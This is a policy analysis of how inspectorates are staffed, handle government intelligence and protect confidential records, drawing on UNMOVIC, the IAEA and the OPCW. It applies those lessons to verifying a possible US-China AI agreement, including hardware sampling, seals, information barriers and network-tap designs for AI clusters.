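Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that when two states make an agreement, they nearly always send their own inspectors. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, puts the figure at 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms in the same Uppsala University database, which covers 1959 to 2015. In agreements with more members, 53 percent of mechanisms use the parties' own inspectors, 26 percent use bodies created by the treaty, and 21 percent use existing outside organisations.

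States seem to prefer an international body when one of them suspects another of cheating. Such bodies conduct 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the database, although they run only 21 percent of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that institutional credibility matters in adversarial cases. That is plausible, but 13 is a small number, and the pattern may only reflect how common institutions are in treaties with many members. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also note that states have tended not to request challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron.

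An agreement between the United States and China would be bilateral and adversarial, so the data don't show which kind of inspector would suit it.

### The Amorim panel's reforms and UNMOVIC's staff

In its March 1999 report, Amorim's panel on Iraq's disarmament also called for a reformed inspectorate with "a clear United Nations identity". It said that anyone serving for a year or more should be an international civil servant under Article 100. It wanted the UN to limit its use of "cost-free personnel", staff whom governments supply at their own expense, and to employ more people directly "wherever operationally possible". The panel also wanted the inspectorate to have independent funding, buy its own equipment and do more of its own scientific analysis.

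These limits still allowed some secondment. The panel wanted a roster of specialists for short assignments, and some of them would inevitably come from government laboratories.

Resolution 1284 set up UNMOVIC that December and, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, required it to operate as the panel had recommended. France, Russia and China were among the Security Council members that abstained. The Secretary-General appointed Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had led the IAEA from 1981 to 1997, as UNMOVIC's chairman. The Secretary-General also appointed a College of Commissioners, made up of 16 advisers, to review the chairman's policies and reports.

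The biggest change from UNSCOM to UNMOVIC was in funding. Blix (2000) explained in a lecture to UNMOVIC's trainees, *The Role of International Monitoring, Inspection and Verification*, that UNSCOM had relied on voluntary contributions for its staff and equipment. Only a limited number of states had contributed, so people had stopped seeing its staff as representatives of the whole UN. UNMOVIC was funded by 0.8 percent of the proceeds of Iraq's oil sales, which the UN held, so it could hire widely and buy what it needed.

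By November 2002, shortly before it returned to Iraq, UNMOVIC had 270 staff from 44 countries, about three times as many countries as UNSCOM had drawn on. MacAskill, in *Blix offers assurances on 'spies'*, reports that 27 were American, 25 French, 22 Russian and 13 British. The UN paid all the staff, and UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* describes them as UN employees, but governments had provided about half of them. UNMOVIC had recruited the rest through advertisements.

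Paying inspectors directly gave governments less power over them. But an inspector nominated by a defence ministry might still expect to go back there, and might want to bring something useful. When Iraq's foreign minister, Naji Sabri, asked for a guarantee that there would be no more spies, Blix answered that "we can never guarantee that we have not been infiltrated". He promised to dismiss anyone he caught, and added that the Iraqis would not have believed a guarantee anyway.

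### The loss of experienced inspectors

Only a quarter of UNMOVIC's staff had worked for UNSCOM. Critics thought attempts to keep UNSCOM's veterans out were politically motivated. The Washington Institute's *From UNSCOM to UNMOVIC* (2000), a report of a policy forum, says that some Security Council members wanted to placate Iraq by preventing UNMOVIC from hiring experienced arms control professionals. It also objects that Resolution 1284 emphasized supervising the chairman more than controlling Iraq.

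Blix confirmed part of this in an interview for Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections*. He said some governments had wanted an entirely new staff, but he refused because he wanted "both innovation and institutional memory". Former UNSCOM staff had to apply and compete with outsiders.

The new rules were only part of the reason for the loss. Blix estimated that at least two-thirds of UNSCOM's staff had already left, most of them after its work in Baghdad collapsed at the end of 1998. Any inspectorate that loses access for years is likely to lose people, however it recruits them. UNMOVIC relied on training to make up for some of this, though training could not replace former inspectors' memories of the sites. According to the Iraq Inquiry, about 100 of UNMOVIC's 260 staff were inspectors by early 2003, and a training programme was expected to create a pool of 350 qualified experts.

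Blix thought the IAEA had a better model. He told International Information Programs, a US government information service, that its safeguards department had 600 long-serving international civil servants, and he partly credited them for the calmer tone of its inspections. Independent staff can report honestly on what they see, but they also need to know where to look, and the same department had overlooked Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991.

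### Why inspectorates need governments' intelligence

Before 1991 the IAEA mostly checked what states declared. Blix compared its inspectors to accountants who verify a bank's books and then check the securities in the vault. This method works for declared uranium but does little to reveal an undeclared building. The agency could ask for a special inspection of an undeclared place, but Blix recalled that it received no information pointing to one until 1992, when it received information about North Korea. That information came partly from satellite images, which the agency had not had before.

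The IAEA began to accept intelligence from its member states after the discoveries in Iraq, according to *Spring 2021 (35.1) Review* (2021), a review of a book on the subject. Acton (2014) argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* that inspectorates and intelligence agencies need each other, because agencies are better at finding the first signs of a hidden site and inspectorates have the legitimacy to go there and confirm or disprove the suspicion. Acton considers sharing intelligence risky for both but critical to effective verification.

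Hibbs (2012) observed in *Intel Inside* that specialists had been changing the IAEA's system for a decade without explaining the changes to outsiders, including the agency's own member states. This was unwise, because a state that agreed to have its uranium counted may be alarmed to find inspectors following up intelligence from its enemies.

### The disclosure dilemma

Governments with evidence of cheating often keep it to themselves, because an accusation could expose an informant. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that an inspectorate can solve this problem if it can examine and act on the evidence without sharing it widely.

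Let *D* be the value to state B of exposing a violation by state A, *L* the loss to B if A discovers the source, and *q* the chance that sharing leads to that discovery. B gains from sharing if

*D* > *q* × *L*

In an example with invented numbers, B values exposing the violation at 10 and protecting its informant at 40. B will stay silent if sharing is certain to expose the informant, but it will share if it believes the inspectorate can keep that risk below 25 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, the expected loss is 4, so B gains 6 overall.

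Carnegie and Carson tested the theory with data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and an analysis of all cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, governments shared more with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The effect is hard to isolate because the IAEA changed its practices at about the time the Cold War ended and Iraq's programme came to light, and both events could also have made governments more willing to share. It is still plausible that better protection increased sharing, since few intelligence services would give a valuable secret to an organisation known for leaks.

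Carnegie and Carson also warn that protected sharing gives well-informed states "a subtle form of influence". A government can report a rival's secret plant and say nothing about an ally's. Even if every tip is true, the inspectorate will spend more of its time on the rivals of the governments with the best intelligence.

Secrecy can also make it harder for an accused state to defend itself. In 2008 the IAEA questioned Iran about documents that appeared to describe work on nuclear weapons. The agency had received much of the material only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies. Iran called the documents forgeries and may well have been lying, but a state accused with forged documents would have needed those copies to prove the forgery.

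### Blix's one-way rule

An inspectorate that trades information for tips ends up gathering intelligence for the governments that supply them. This partly happened to UNSCOM, whose inspectors' observations went to the governments helping it. To prevent this, the Amorim panel recommended that the relationship with intelligence providers be "one-way only", so that a government could give the inspectorate a tip but would get no information in return. Inspectors could still ask the government questions to clarify the tip, and they were to judge it only by its credibility and relevance to their mandate.

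Blix had handled intelligence in a similar way at the IAEA, and he explained to Arms Control Today how he would do so at UNMOVIC. All intelligence would go to one specialist, and only the specialist and the chairman would see everything. The specialist would assess it critically, if necessary with help from an expert on chemical or biological weapons. If UNMOVIC wanted to use it for an inspection or an interview, the supplier would first have to agree that this would not endanger the source. Blix declined to take any intelligence until he had hired the specialist.

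Keeping intelligence with so few people reduced the number who could leak it, and the supplier's veto addressed the disclosure dilemma. But the veto also meant that UNMOVIC could hold a credible tip it was not allowed to act on, while the supplier chose when the tip could be used.

In his lecture to the trainees, Blix also ruled out electronic eavesdropping, whether or not the Security Council's resolutions would have allowed it. UNMOVIC so gave up the kind of evidence UNSCOM had collected with its scanners. Inspectors were to keep confidential anything they happened to learn about Iraq's conventional weapons.

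The rule had two limits from the start. UNMOVIC might have to tell intelligence agencies what it was interested in so that they would know what to offer. It also reported to the Security Council, whose members included the governments most likely to supply tips. Blix contrasted this with the IAEA, whose agreements with states require confidentiality. Although the one-way rule could prevent private deals, governments that supplied intelligence could still see UNMOVIC's official findings.

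### How information can still reach the suppliers

A government that supplies intelligence can use a tip to steer inspectors. Suppose B wants to learn about a guarded building in A that has nothing to do with banned weapons. It tells the inspectorate that the building contains missile parts. The inspectors search it, find none and describe the search in a report that B will eventually read. B may not need the report if it can watch the building by satellite or listen to radio traffic as the guards react to the visit. Inspections in Iraq set off that kind of radio traffic.

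Requiring a second source makes this harder, and Blix favoured having several sources because there was so much disinformation. But the sources must be independent, since two governments may be repeating the same informant. An inspectorate can also record whether each supplier's earlier tips were accurate. If a search finds nothing, the inspectorate's report can leave out the building's layout and the names of the people who work there.

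A supplier can also learn whether inspectors have other evidence about a site from how soon they visit it. Suppose B sends an inspectorate a list of suspicious sites and believes there is a 20 percent chance that the inspectorate already has other evidence about each one. The inspectorate visits 80 percent of the sites for which it has other evidence within a week, but only 10 percent of the rest. When B sees inspectors arrive at a site within the week, it can raise its estimate to 67 percent. If the inspectorate delayed some urgent visits and added random ones, so that the rates became 50 and 30 percent, a visit within the week would raise B's estimate only to 29 percent. However, inspectors would reach some of the most suspicious sites later.

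A rule against giving information to governments cannot stop it from leaking or being stolen. In MacAskill's *Blix I was a target too*, Blix describes how a US official, John Wolf, showed him photographs of an Iraqi drone and a cluster bomb. Blix believed that they could only have come from inside the UN weapons office. He thought somebody might have broken into the office's secure fax. He also considered it possible, but unlikely, that a member of staff had handed them over. Wolf would not tell him how he had got them, and Blix's suspicion is not proof.

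### The Iranian archive

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large archive of documents about Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Israel's Prime Minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented some of them on television on 30 April. Eight days later the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal, which Netanyahu had long opposed. Israel also gave material from the archive to the IAEA.

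The agency therefore had to assess evidence that might be accurate even though its supplier was using it in a political campaign. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, said that the IAEA took no information at face value. In September 2018 Netanyahu publicly urged him to inspect another warehouse, at Turquzabad in Tehran, but inspectors did not take samples there until February 2019, after Iran had removed containers from the site. The samples still contained particles of processed uranium, which Iran had not declared at that location.

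In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two more undeclared sites. Iran refused for months, arguing that allegations from foreign intelligence services did not oblige it to grant access. It agreed that August, after the IAEA's Board of Governors called on it to cooperate. Inspectors found traces of uranium at both sites.

The samples mattered more than the documents because the IAEA collected them itself and could have them analysed without Israel's help. A forger could have invented the papers but would have found it much harder to plant the right particles in the right buildings. Israel still influenced the agency's priorities, though, because it had chosen the country and the period that inspectors would investigate. Its own nuclear programme was not open to the same scrutiny, since Israel has never joined the NPT.

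Caution may also have kept inspectors from finding the containers at Turquzabad, but a faster visit would have made it look as though a prime minister could direct them by giving a speech. An inspectorate can reduce that problem by setting a deadline for acting on any credible tip, regardless of who supplies it or whether they have made it public.

### Where AI inspectors would come from

Most of the people best able to judge an AI model work for the companies that an inspectorate would examine. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI earn $500,000 to $3 million. Traditional arms control recruits from fields where experts have fewer private-sector alternatives.

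*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how slow procedures and pressure to balance nationalities have made it hard for the European Commission's AI Office to fill its posts, including senior ones. People who can evaluate AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are even scarcer. UNMOVIC drew its staff from 44 countries to look impartial, but an AI inspectorate that required a similar mix might leave important jobs unfilled.

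The supply of suitable people is larger than the pay gap suggests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. An AI inspectorate that wanted a pool of 350 experts, as UNMOVIC did, would need to attract one in 200 of those attendees. Many jobs would not require experience at a leading laboratory. For research on AI verification, Baker and colleagues consider a background in computer security especially useful, along with knowledge of software, machine learning and computing hardware. Hardware inspectors could come from chip companies, universities and firms that run ordinary data centres.

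Human assessors would be harder to find, because they would need to understand recent training methods well enough to notice when something was missing. Academics are an obvious source, but AI companies fund some of their research and hire many of their students. Staff at government institutes that test AI models have the right skills but are clearly loyal to their own governments. Former company engineers may still own shares in their old employer or, worse, in a competitor.

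Scher and colleagues expect that AI researchers could lose their jobs if the treaty halted some AI research, and they cite a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. An inspectorate could hire some of the displaced AI researchers, who would know how to recognise forbidden work but also how to resume it if the treaty collapsed.

High salaries could solve part of the problem. Paying a hundred assessors $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, less than the hundreds of millions that Harack and colleagues estimate for creating one of the largest models. Governments would have to pay these assessors above normal international scales, and the other inspectors might resent it.

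The inspectorate would also have to consider where assessors work after they leave. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already drives away expertise. For AI, the greater worry is that an assessor who has seen one company's methods will join another. By the end of a two-year ban on working for AI developers, those secrets could have lost much of their value, since AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. But the ban would also leave the assessor out of date and without an obvious employer. If the inspectorate paid full salary during the ban, an assessor who worked for three years would cost it five years of pay.

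Most candidates would have ties to a leading laboratory or powerful state. Rather than exclude them all, a more realistic rule would make them declare their ties, sell conflicting shares and accept the ban on their next job. Each side could then approve one member of every pair of assessors, and both members would have to sign the verdict. Pairing would make a biased verdict less likely, but it would double the number of people who see the secret.

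### Staff and intelligence in the 2025 draft treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would use national inspectors for much of this work. Any training run above 10²² arithmetic operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The two countries would also provide auditors to work inside selected high-risk organisations. Both the inspected party and the party requesting a challenge inspection of a suspected site would have to approve the inspection team. An international technical body would coordinate the system under a council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. The article establishing this body contains no rule on its staff's nationality, pay or later employment.

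Staff would have to protect commercial and state secrets, and inspectors could not take storage devices or data away from training sites. Scher and colleagues note in their commentary that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks. The treaty's article on information makes exposing a whistleblower a violation, but it sets no penalty for an inspector who passes on a training method. Since an inspector could memorize a method, a serious version of the treaty would need to set one and specify which country could prosecute.

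The draft openly relies on national intelligence. Each party would use satellites, intercepted signals and other means to check on the others, and all would promise not to interfere with this monitoring. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and the technical body would give both countries all the information it received or generated, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither country would accept a verdict it had not reached through its own analysis.

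They are probably right about that, but unfiltered sharing defeats two other parts of the design. Inspectors on a challenge visit are supposed to tell the council only what is relevant to the agreement, but any inspection results that reached the technical body would go to both governments in full. The provision also recreates the disclosure dilemma. If Japan had an informant in a Chinese laboratory and told the technical body about a forbidden training run, the body would have to pass the tip to China. The draft requires the body to protect confidential information and whistleblowers' identities, but Japan would have to trust that this protection would override a flat instruction to withhold nothing.

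The treaty could give both the United States and China the declarations, camera records and compliance findings, because each needs them to check the other. Tips from governments would stay with a small office, as under Blix, and be shared further only with the supplier's permission. Intelligence services call this practice originator control, and the draft's commentary already mentions it as a possible model for protecting secrets in another part of the treaty.

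An AI inspectorate would also need fewer tips if it collected some information itself. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a monitoring network that uses data on electricity and chip exports. Anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation. The network would work best for large sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre equivalent to about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but expect finding one below 100 to be quite difficult. For the smallest sites, an inspectorate would still depend on whistleblowers and on governments willing to share what they knew.

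## Controlling inspectors' equipment and records

Inspectors need instruments, and whoever supplies the instruments can misuse them. A camera from the verifying state may collect more than the agreement allows, as the antennas hidden in UNSCOM's video equipment reportedly did. If the inspected state supplies the camera, it can rig it to show compliance whatever is in front of the lens. Records are also a risk, because a rival that can't enter a site may be able to steal the inspectors' notes on it. Arms control has partial answers to these problems, and researchers are now adapting them to data centres.

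### Checking a device that a rival has supplied

Under START I, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, the host supplied some of the inspectors' equipment and checked whatever they brought themselves. Baker notes that the inspectors could then test the equipment for sabotage, for instance by measuring an object whose properties they already knew. That works well for a tape measure or a set of scales, but a computerised detector could pass the test and behave differently later, so both sides need to know what is inside it.

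The two sides can design the device together, using parts simple enough for engineers from both to understand. This takes time, and Harack and colleagues note that work on the INF Treaty's equipment for checking missiles began years before the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty. They expect that some hardware for verifying AI agreements may also need to be designed and built jointly.

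Sharing a design does not prove that the delivered device matches it, so the host examines the device on arrival and may weigh it, X-ray it or open the case. Because a thorough examination can destroy a device, the supplier can deliver more units than the inspectors need and let the host pick some at random to dismantle.

Suppose state B delivers ten identical-looking cameras for state A's data centre and has hidden a transmitter in one of them. A picks five at random and takes them apart. It finds the transmitter half the time, because the rigged camera is equally likely to be among the five it dismantles or the five it keeps. If B rigs two cameras, A misses both only when it picks all five from the eight unmodified ones. There are 252 ways to choose five cameras from ten, and 56 of them avoid both rigged cameras, so A catches B 78 percent of the time.

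These figures assume that A recognises a rigged camera whenever it opens one. If it would notice the transmitter only 40 percent of the time, its chances are much worse:

| Rigged cameras out of ten | A always recognises the transmitter | A recognises it 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 78% | 36% |
| 3 | 92% | 50% |

The risk also depends on how many cameras A installs. If B has rigged one camera and A installs all five that it did not dismantle, the transmitter has a 50 percent chance of getting into the data centre. If A needs only one camera and picks it at random from those five, the chance falls to 10 percent.

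When A supplies the equipment, B instead chooses which units to take home and dismantle. B has to do this before anyone uses the equipment, because A will not let a device leave the country after it has measured something secret.

Random selection is a good defence when a cheat needs many altered devices. Harack and colleagues warn that it fails when one is enough, as when a single rigged component would expose all the data passing through a group of AI chips. They also doubt that anyone could tell whether one of the most advanced chips had been rigged. Such a chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and the known ways of mapping them destroy the chip. Even if the dismantled chip was clean, there is no known way to prove that the next one is identical.

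*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for MIRI, describes how researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no components and left the layout alone, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Inspectors could use older chips, which have a single layer of much larger parts that both sides can photograph, but these would be too slow for much of the work of checking an AI model.

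### Seals and joint custody

A device that passes examination can still be altered afterwards if one side has it alone overnight. To prevent this, the two sides can keep it in a store with two locks, one for each of them, and put seals on the case that show whether anyone has opened it. One simple seal would be adhesive glitter across the edge of the case. The flecks settle in a random pattern, which inspectors would photograph and compare with the case at their next visit. To hide an opening, a forger would have to put every fleck back in its place. Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter as a way to identify individual chips.

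The IAEA protects its surveillance cameras with tamper-indicating devices and authenticates their data to guard against false pictures. But a state has far more time and money than an ordinary burglar, and it can practise on copies of a seal in its own laboratories. Cankaya thinks full assurance against tampering by a state is unlikely in the near future, if it is possible at all. He therefore treats seals as one layer of defence and assumes cameras, sensors or guards will watch the equipment for as long as it is in use.

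### Information barriers

A radiation detector can help confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, but the full reading may reveal how the warhead is built. An information barrier hides the reading by enclosing the detector and a small computer in a sealed box. The computer compares the reading with criteria both sides have agreed, lights a green or red lamp to show the result, and erases the reading. Britain and Norway developed a prototype together from the late 2000s to practise checking warheads without showing Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, how to make one.

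Simpler barriers have worked for years. In inspections under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the host opened the front end of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads. Inspectors could count the warheads by the bumps in the cover without seeing their technical features.

With an electronic barrier, the verifying state must be sure that the measurement, not a hidden switch, controls the lamp, and the inspected state must be sure that the barrier reveals only the lamp's colour. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, but have failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips. A barrier for AI would have to perform a much harder task than comparing a radiation reading with a threshold, so this history counts against any plan that depends on one jointly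 trusted computer.

### Managed access to sites

Managed access applies the same idea to a whole site, through agreed limits on what inspectors may see, touch, record or take away. *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), a letter from Iran that the IAEA published, describes the agency's version. Article 7 of the Additional Protocol lets a state ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, meet safety rules, or stop the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons. Iran's safeguards agreement also allows it to keep especially sensitive design documents in Iran, where inspectors can read them without taking a copy to Vienna.

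The United States has a similar arrangement, under which its companies can ask the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, to prevent information from being physically sent to the IAEA. The NRC treats this separately from a request to keep the information from the public, since a document can be too sensitive to publish but safe enough to send to inspectors who must protect it.

At a data centre, the operator could switch off screens, set the route of the visit and take any photographs itself while the inspectors watched. It could also cover some equipment to protect trade secrets, but the covers can also hide forbidden machines. To address this, inspectors could choose a few covered racks at random and have the operator prove by some other means what they contain. Governments can also reduce the need for covers by following Harack and colleagues' advice to keep military hardware and other sensitive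 assets away from AI infrastructure.

### The IAEA's confidentiality rules and record

Inspectors leave a site with notes, measurements and memories. The IAEA's written rules on these are strict. The safeguards texts collected by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) require the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Staff may disclose them only to the Director General and to colleagues he has authorised because their work requires it. Under the staff regulations quoted in Iran's letter, the duty of secrecy continues after an employee leaves. The agency must also ask a state for no more information than it needs, and it needs the state's consent to publish even summaries of its nuclear material.

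In its history of safeguards, the IAEA (1998) stated that there had been no "substantiated case" of improper disclosure since 1970, and that no government under safeguards had complained of one. The claim about complaints is now out of date. Iran first complained in September 2005 that the Western press was publishing confidential reports before the Board of Governors had met to discuss them, and it has complained many times since.

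In December 2020 Reuters obtained a confidential report on Iran's plan to install more advanced centrifuges at Natanz. Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Kazem Gharibabadi, protested the leak (Press TV, *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info after report leaked*, 2020). In a letter to the agency two months later, he identified the website the IAEA used to distribute its reports as a likely weakness. It had more than 1,000 users from all member states, including diplomats who had left their posts but still had active accounts. He also asked the agency to investigate a former senior official whom Iran accused of breaching confidentiality.

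Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak* quotes Gharibabadi objecting to both the leaks and the amount of detail in the reports. In IRNA's *Iran urges IAEA to halt disclosure about confidential information* (2021), a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation called the release of its secrets routine and threatened to review relations with the agency. In September 2026 Iran went further, saying that breaches at the IAEA had exposed information later used to sabotage its nuclear plants, according to IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026). No public evidence links a particular leak to a particular act of sabotage.

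The leaks to the press certainly happened, since the news agencies quote the documents. But so many people can open a report that the most likely sources are member governments, and none of these episodes shows that an inspector gave away a secret. The IAEA's claim about disclosures by its own staff may still be true. Outsiders can't easily check it, because whoever investigates decides what counts as "substantiated", and the agency is not open about its records. The National Security Archive's *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* found no formal system for requesting the agency's documents. Researchers who began asking in late 2014 whether the agency had a disclosure policy got no answer.

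Gharibabadi's best proposal was a commission, similar to one at the OPCW, that would monitor confidentiality and settle disputes about it. The inspectorate would then no longer be the only judge of complaints against itself. His demand that the IAEA publish reports on Iran only with Iran's consent is much harder to accept, because a state breaking the rules could suppress the evidence by withholding consent.

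### Spying on inspectorates

A state can obtain an inspectorate's secrets without recruiting an inspector. The IAEA reported to its Board in May 2025 that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Such documents could help an inspected state prepare its answers by showing what inspectors already knew and what they were likely to ask next.

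In April 2018 Russian military intelligence tried to break into the OPCW's wireless network. The OPCW was then examining the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain had blamed Russia for the attack. On 13 April the Dutch security services caught four Russian officers in The Hague, with hacking equipment in the boot of a hired car parked at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters. The Dutch government expelled the four men, and in October it made the affair public. Russia denied that they had been spying.

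In both cases, the state that wanted the information was also a member of the inspectorate and a suspect in one of its inquiries. An AI inspectorate would attract even more spying, because stolen files could help a state catch up with a competitor as well as avoid an adverse finding.

Even good security may fail eventually. If an inspectorate has a 5 percent chance of a serious break-in each year, it has about a 40 percent chance of at least one in ten years. A break-in during the tenth year would expose ten years of records if the inspectorate had kept everything, but only one year's if it deleted records after twelve months. Deletion could also destroy the only evidence that a state was cheating.

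The inspectorate can avoid this choice by leaving the records with the inspected state and keeping only a hash of each one, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash, so the inspectorate will notice if the state later hands over an altered record. A thief who breaks into the inspectorate will find only the hashes, and nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash.

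### What a data centre's records can reveal

Harack and colleagues expect an inspector walking through a data centre to learn little that is sensitive, but they are more cautious about instruments. Cameras, microphones and radar could be used to watch for tampering without recording what the chips are doing. Measuring a chip's power use a thousand times a second, however, can leak data from the model it is running, even if the chip encrypts its work. Power-use totals over a longer period avoid this risk but still show roughly how much computing took place.

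Any precisely timestamped sensor reading can also reveal a location. If several instruments record the same loud noise or electrical pulse, an analyst can compare the times to work out where each instrument is. This would matter most to a military that had agreed to let others monitor its chips but wanted to keep their locations secret.

Daley warns that even plain totals become revealing when a rival combines them with other sources. Suppose inspectors follow every rule, and A's monthly reports contain only the number of chips in use, which is not secret. The number jumps from 40,000 to 90,000 in March, stays there for ten weeks, and then falls. In August, A's leading laboratory releases a new model. When the number jumps again the following January, B can guess that another model will be ready around June. If job advertisements show that the laboratory has been hiring biologists, B may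 also guess what the model is for.

Harack and colleagues were discussing what a person can perceive during a visit, so Daley's point does not contradict theirs. But Daley's point does mean that a safe visit is not enough to make an inspection safe, because the inspected state has to consider everything the inspectorate collects over the life of the agreement.

### The requirement of filterability

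Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability, which means that a monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, both by technical means and by the way the inspectorate is organised. The inspected state must also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Daley says it is not enough to promise that inspectors will ignore whatever else they notice.

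To put this into practice, he wants a technical body to state in advance what each monitoring method can reveal beyond the verdict. The body would then test how much leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. Even a system that answers only yes or no can reveal a lot if it is questioned repeatedly. If A has up to 100,000 chips at a site, B can ask whether there are more than 50,000, then, depending on the answer, whether there are more than 25,000 or 75,000, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so after ten questions B knows the number to within about 100. The agreement would therefore have to fix the questions as well as the form of the answers.

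Daley cites recent research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that filterability could work for a whole system facing a hostile state. Filterability also can't limit what intelligence services learn elsewhere. In the monthly reports example, even if A reported only whether it had stayed below its limit, B could still watch the site's power supply by satellite. Filterability can stop the inspectorate from adding to what B knows, and an inspectorate can't reasonably promise more than that.

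### Recording a cluster's traffic with network taps

Two designs try to meet this kind of requirement by recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster, a group of AI chips that work together, while showing the verifying state almost none of it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a network tap on every wire that carries information between the cluster and the outside world. Cankaya's working paper describes a fuller system built around such taps, which would work as follows:

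1. A simple glass splitter copies the light in each fibre-optic cable and sends the copy to the tap. The tap calculates hashes of the traffic without interpreting it.
2. The hashes go to the verifying state. On the way, another splitter gives the inspected state an exact copy, which it compares with its own calculation to make sure the tap is sending nothing else.
3. The inspected state stores the traffic itself, or keeps whatever it needs to reproduce it.
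4. Later, the verifying state picks some of the hashes at random and demands the traffic behind them. The inspected state feeds this into a sealed facility on its own territory, inside the monitored site.
5. In the facility, computers belonging to each side check the traffic against the hashes, repeat the AI computation that supposedly produced it, and look for violations.
6. The two sides' computers compare their verdicts, and only a verdict on which they agree leaves the facility.

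The arrangement avoids the problem that designers of information barriers have failed to solve, because neither side has to trust the other's chips. Each side relies on its own computers and on parts simple enough for both to examine, such as glass splitters and one-way links. The arrangement also leaves the inspectorate with very little to steal, because the confidential traffic never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. Software does the checking, so nobody has to read the traffic or examine the model.

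A dishonest tap could still try to smuggle out data by varying the colour or timing of its light signals. To prevent this, the inspected state would pass the signals through a gateway that converts them from light to electricity and back, and sends them on at slightly random times. The verifying state would get a copy of the gateway's output to confirm that the hashes had not changed.

Checking random samples works much better against large violations than small ones. Suppose a cluster handles a million tasks a day and the verifying state checks 5,000 of them, or 0.5 percent. If 1,000 of the day's tasks are forbidden, the state has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. If only ten are forbidden, the chance is 5 percent that day, but it rises to 78 percent if the cheating continues for 30 days. Cankaya argues that this can be enough, because a state that wants to remain in the agreement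 must never be caught.

That argument depends on what happens after a check fails. A hash may fail to match because of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that altered one digit. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifying state treats every mismatch as a violation, but sampling won't deter cheating if that state accepts every excuse. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure, before the system goes into use, how often innocent mismatches occur, and to agree on a procedure for investigating the rest. They would also have to limit the number of mismatches they tolerate, because a computer in the sealed facility could be rigged to produce them, with each one signalling one bit of secret information.

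Neither design is finished. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device of theirs to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, so a government could afford to find out quickly whether it works. The complete system proposed in the working paper is meant to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors. The paper leaves some hard questions open, such as whether operators can account for all the routine traffic that leaves a cluster but is unrelated to running or training a model. Harack and colleagues add that an operator might hide data in digits that normally look like noise, such as those at the end of a timestamp.

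### Who must still be trusted to build and install the taps

The designs replace trust in the other side's chips with trust in the people who assemble the system. Cankaya calls physical security a prerequisite but leaves secure installation for later work. That is a large omission, because a single untapped cable would make the whole scheme fail.

| Part of the system | Who might corrupt it | What limits the damage |
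|---|---|---|
| Taps | Verifying state | The inspected state sees a copy of everything they send |
| Gateway that cleans the signals | Inspected state | The verifying state compares what went in with what came out |
| Computers in the sealed facility | Either side | No verdict leaves unless both sides' computers agree |
| Cabling, walls and doors | Either side, through its builders, inspectors or guards | Other people who watch the work and return to check it |

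The verifying state has to be sure that the builders did not leave a hidden cable or small radio through which forbidden work could get out, while the inspected state has to be sure that the technicians who handled its most sensitive cables did not leave a transmitter behind. Both are hard to rule out because electronics have become so small. Harack and colleagues even consider whether a small drone could carry a device into the building.

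Cankaya proposes that both sides monitor who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. Sensors supplied by the verifying state would detect suspicious radio or sound signals, but could send out only an alarm. Inspectors would randomly check the splitters and other simple parts, taking one to a laboratory if necessary. Because a rival could bribe or threaten inspectors and guards, the inspected state could insist on teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

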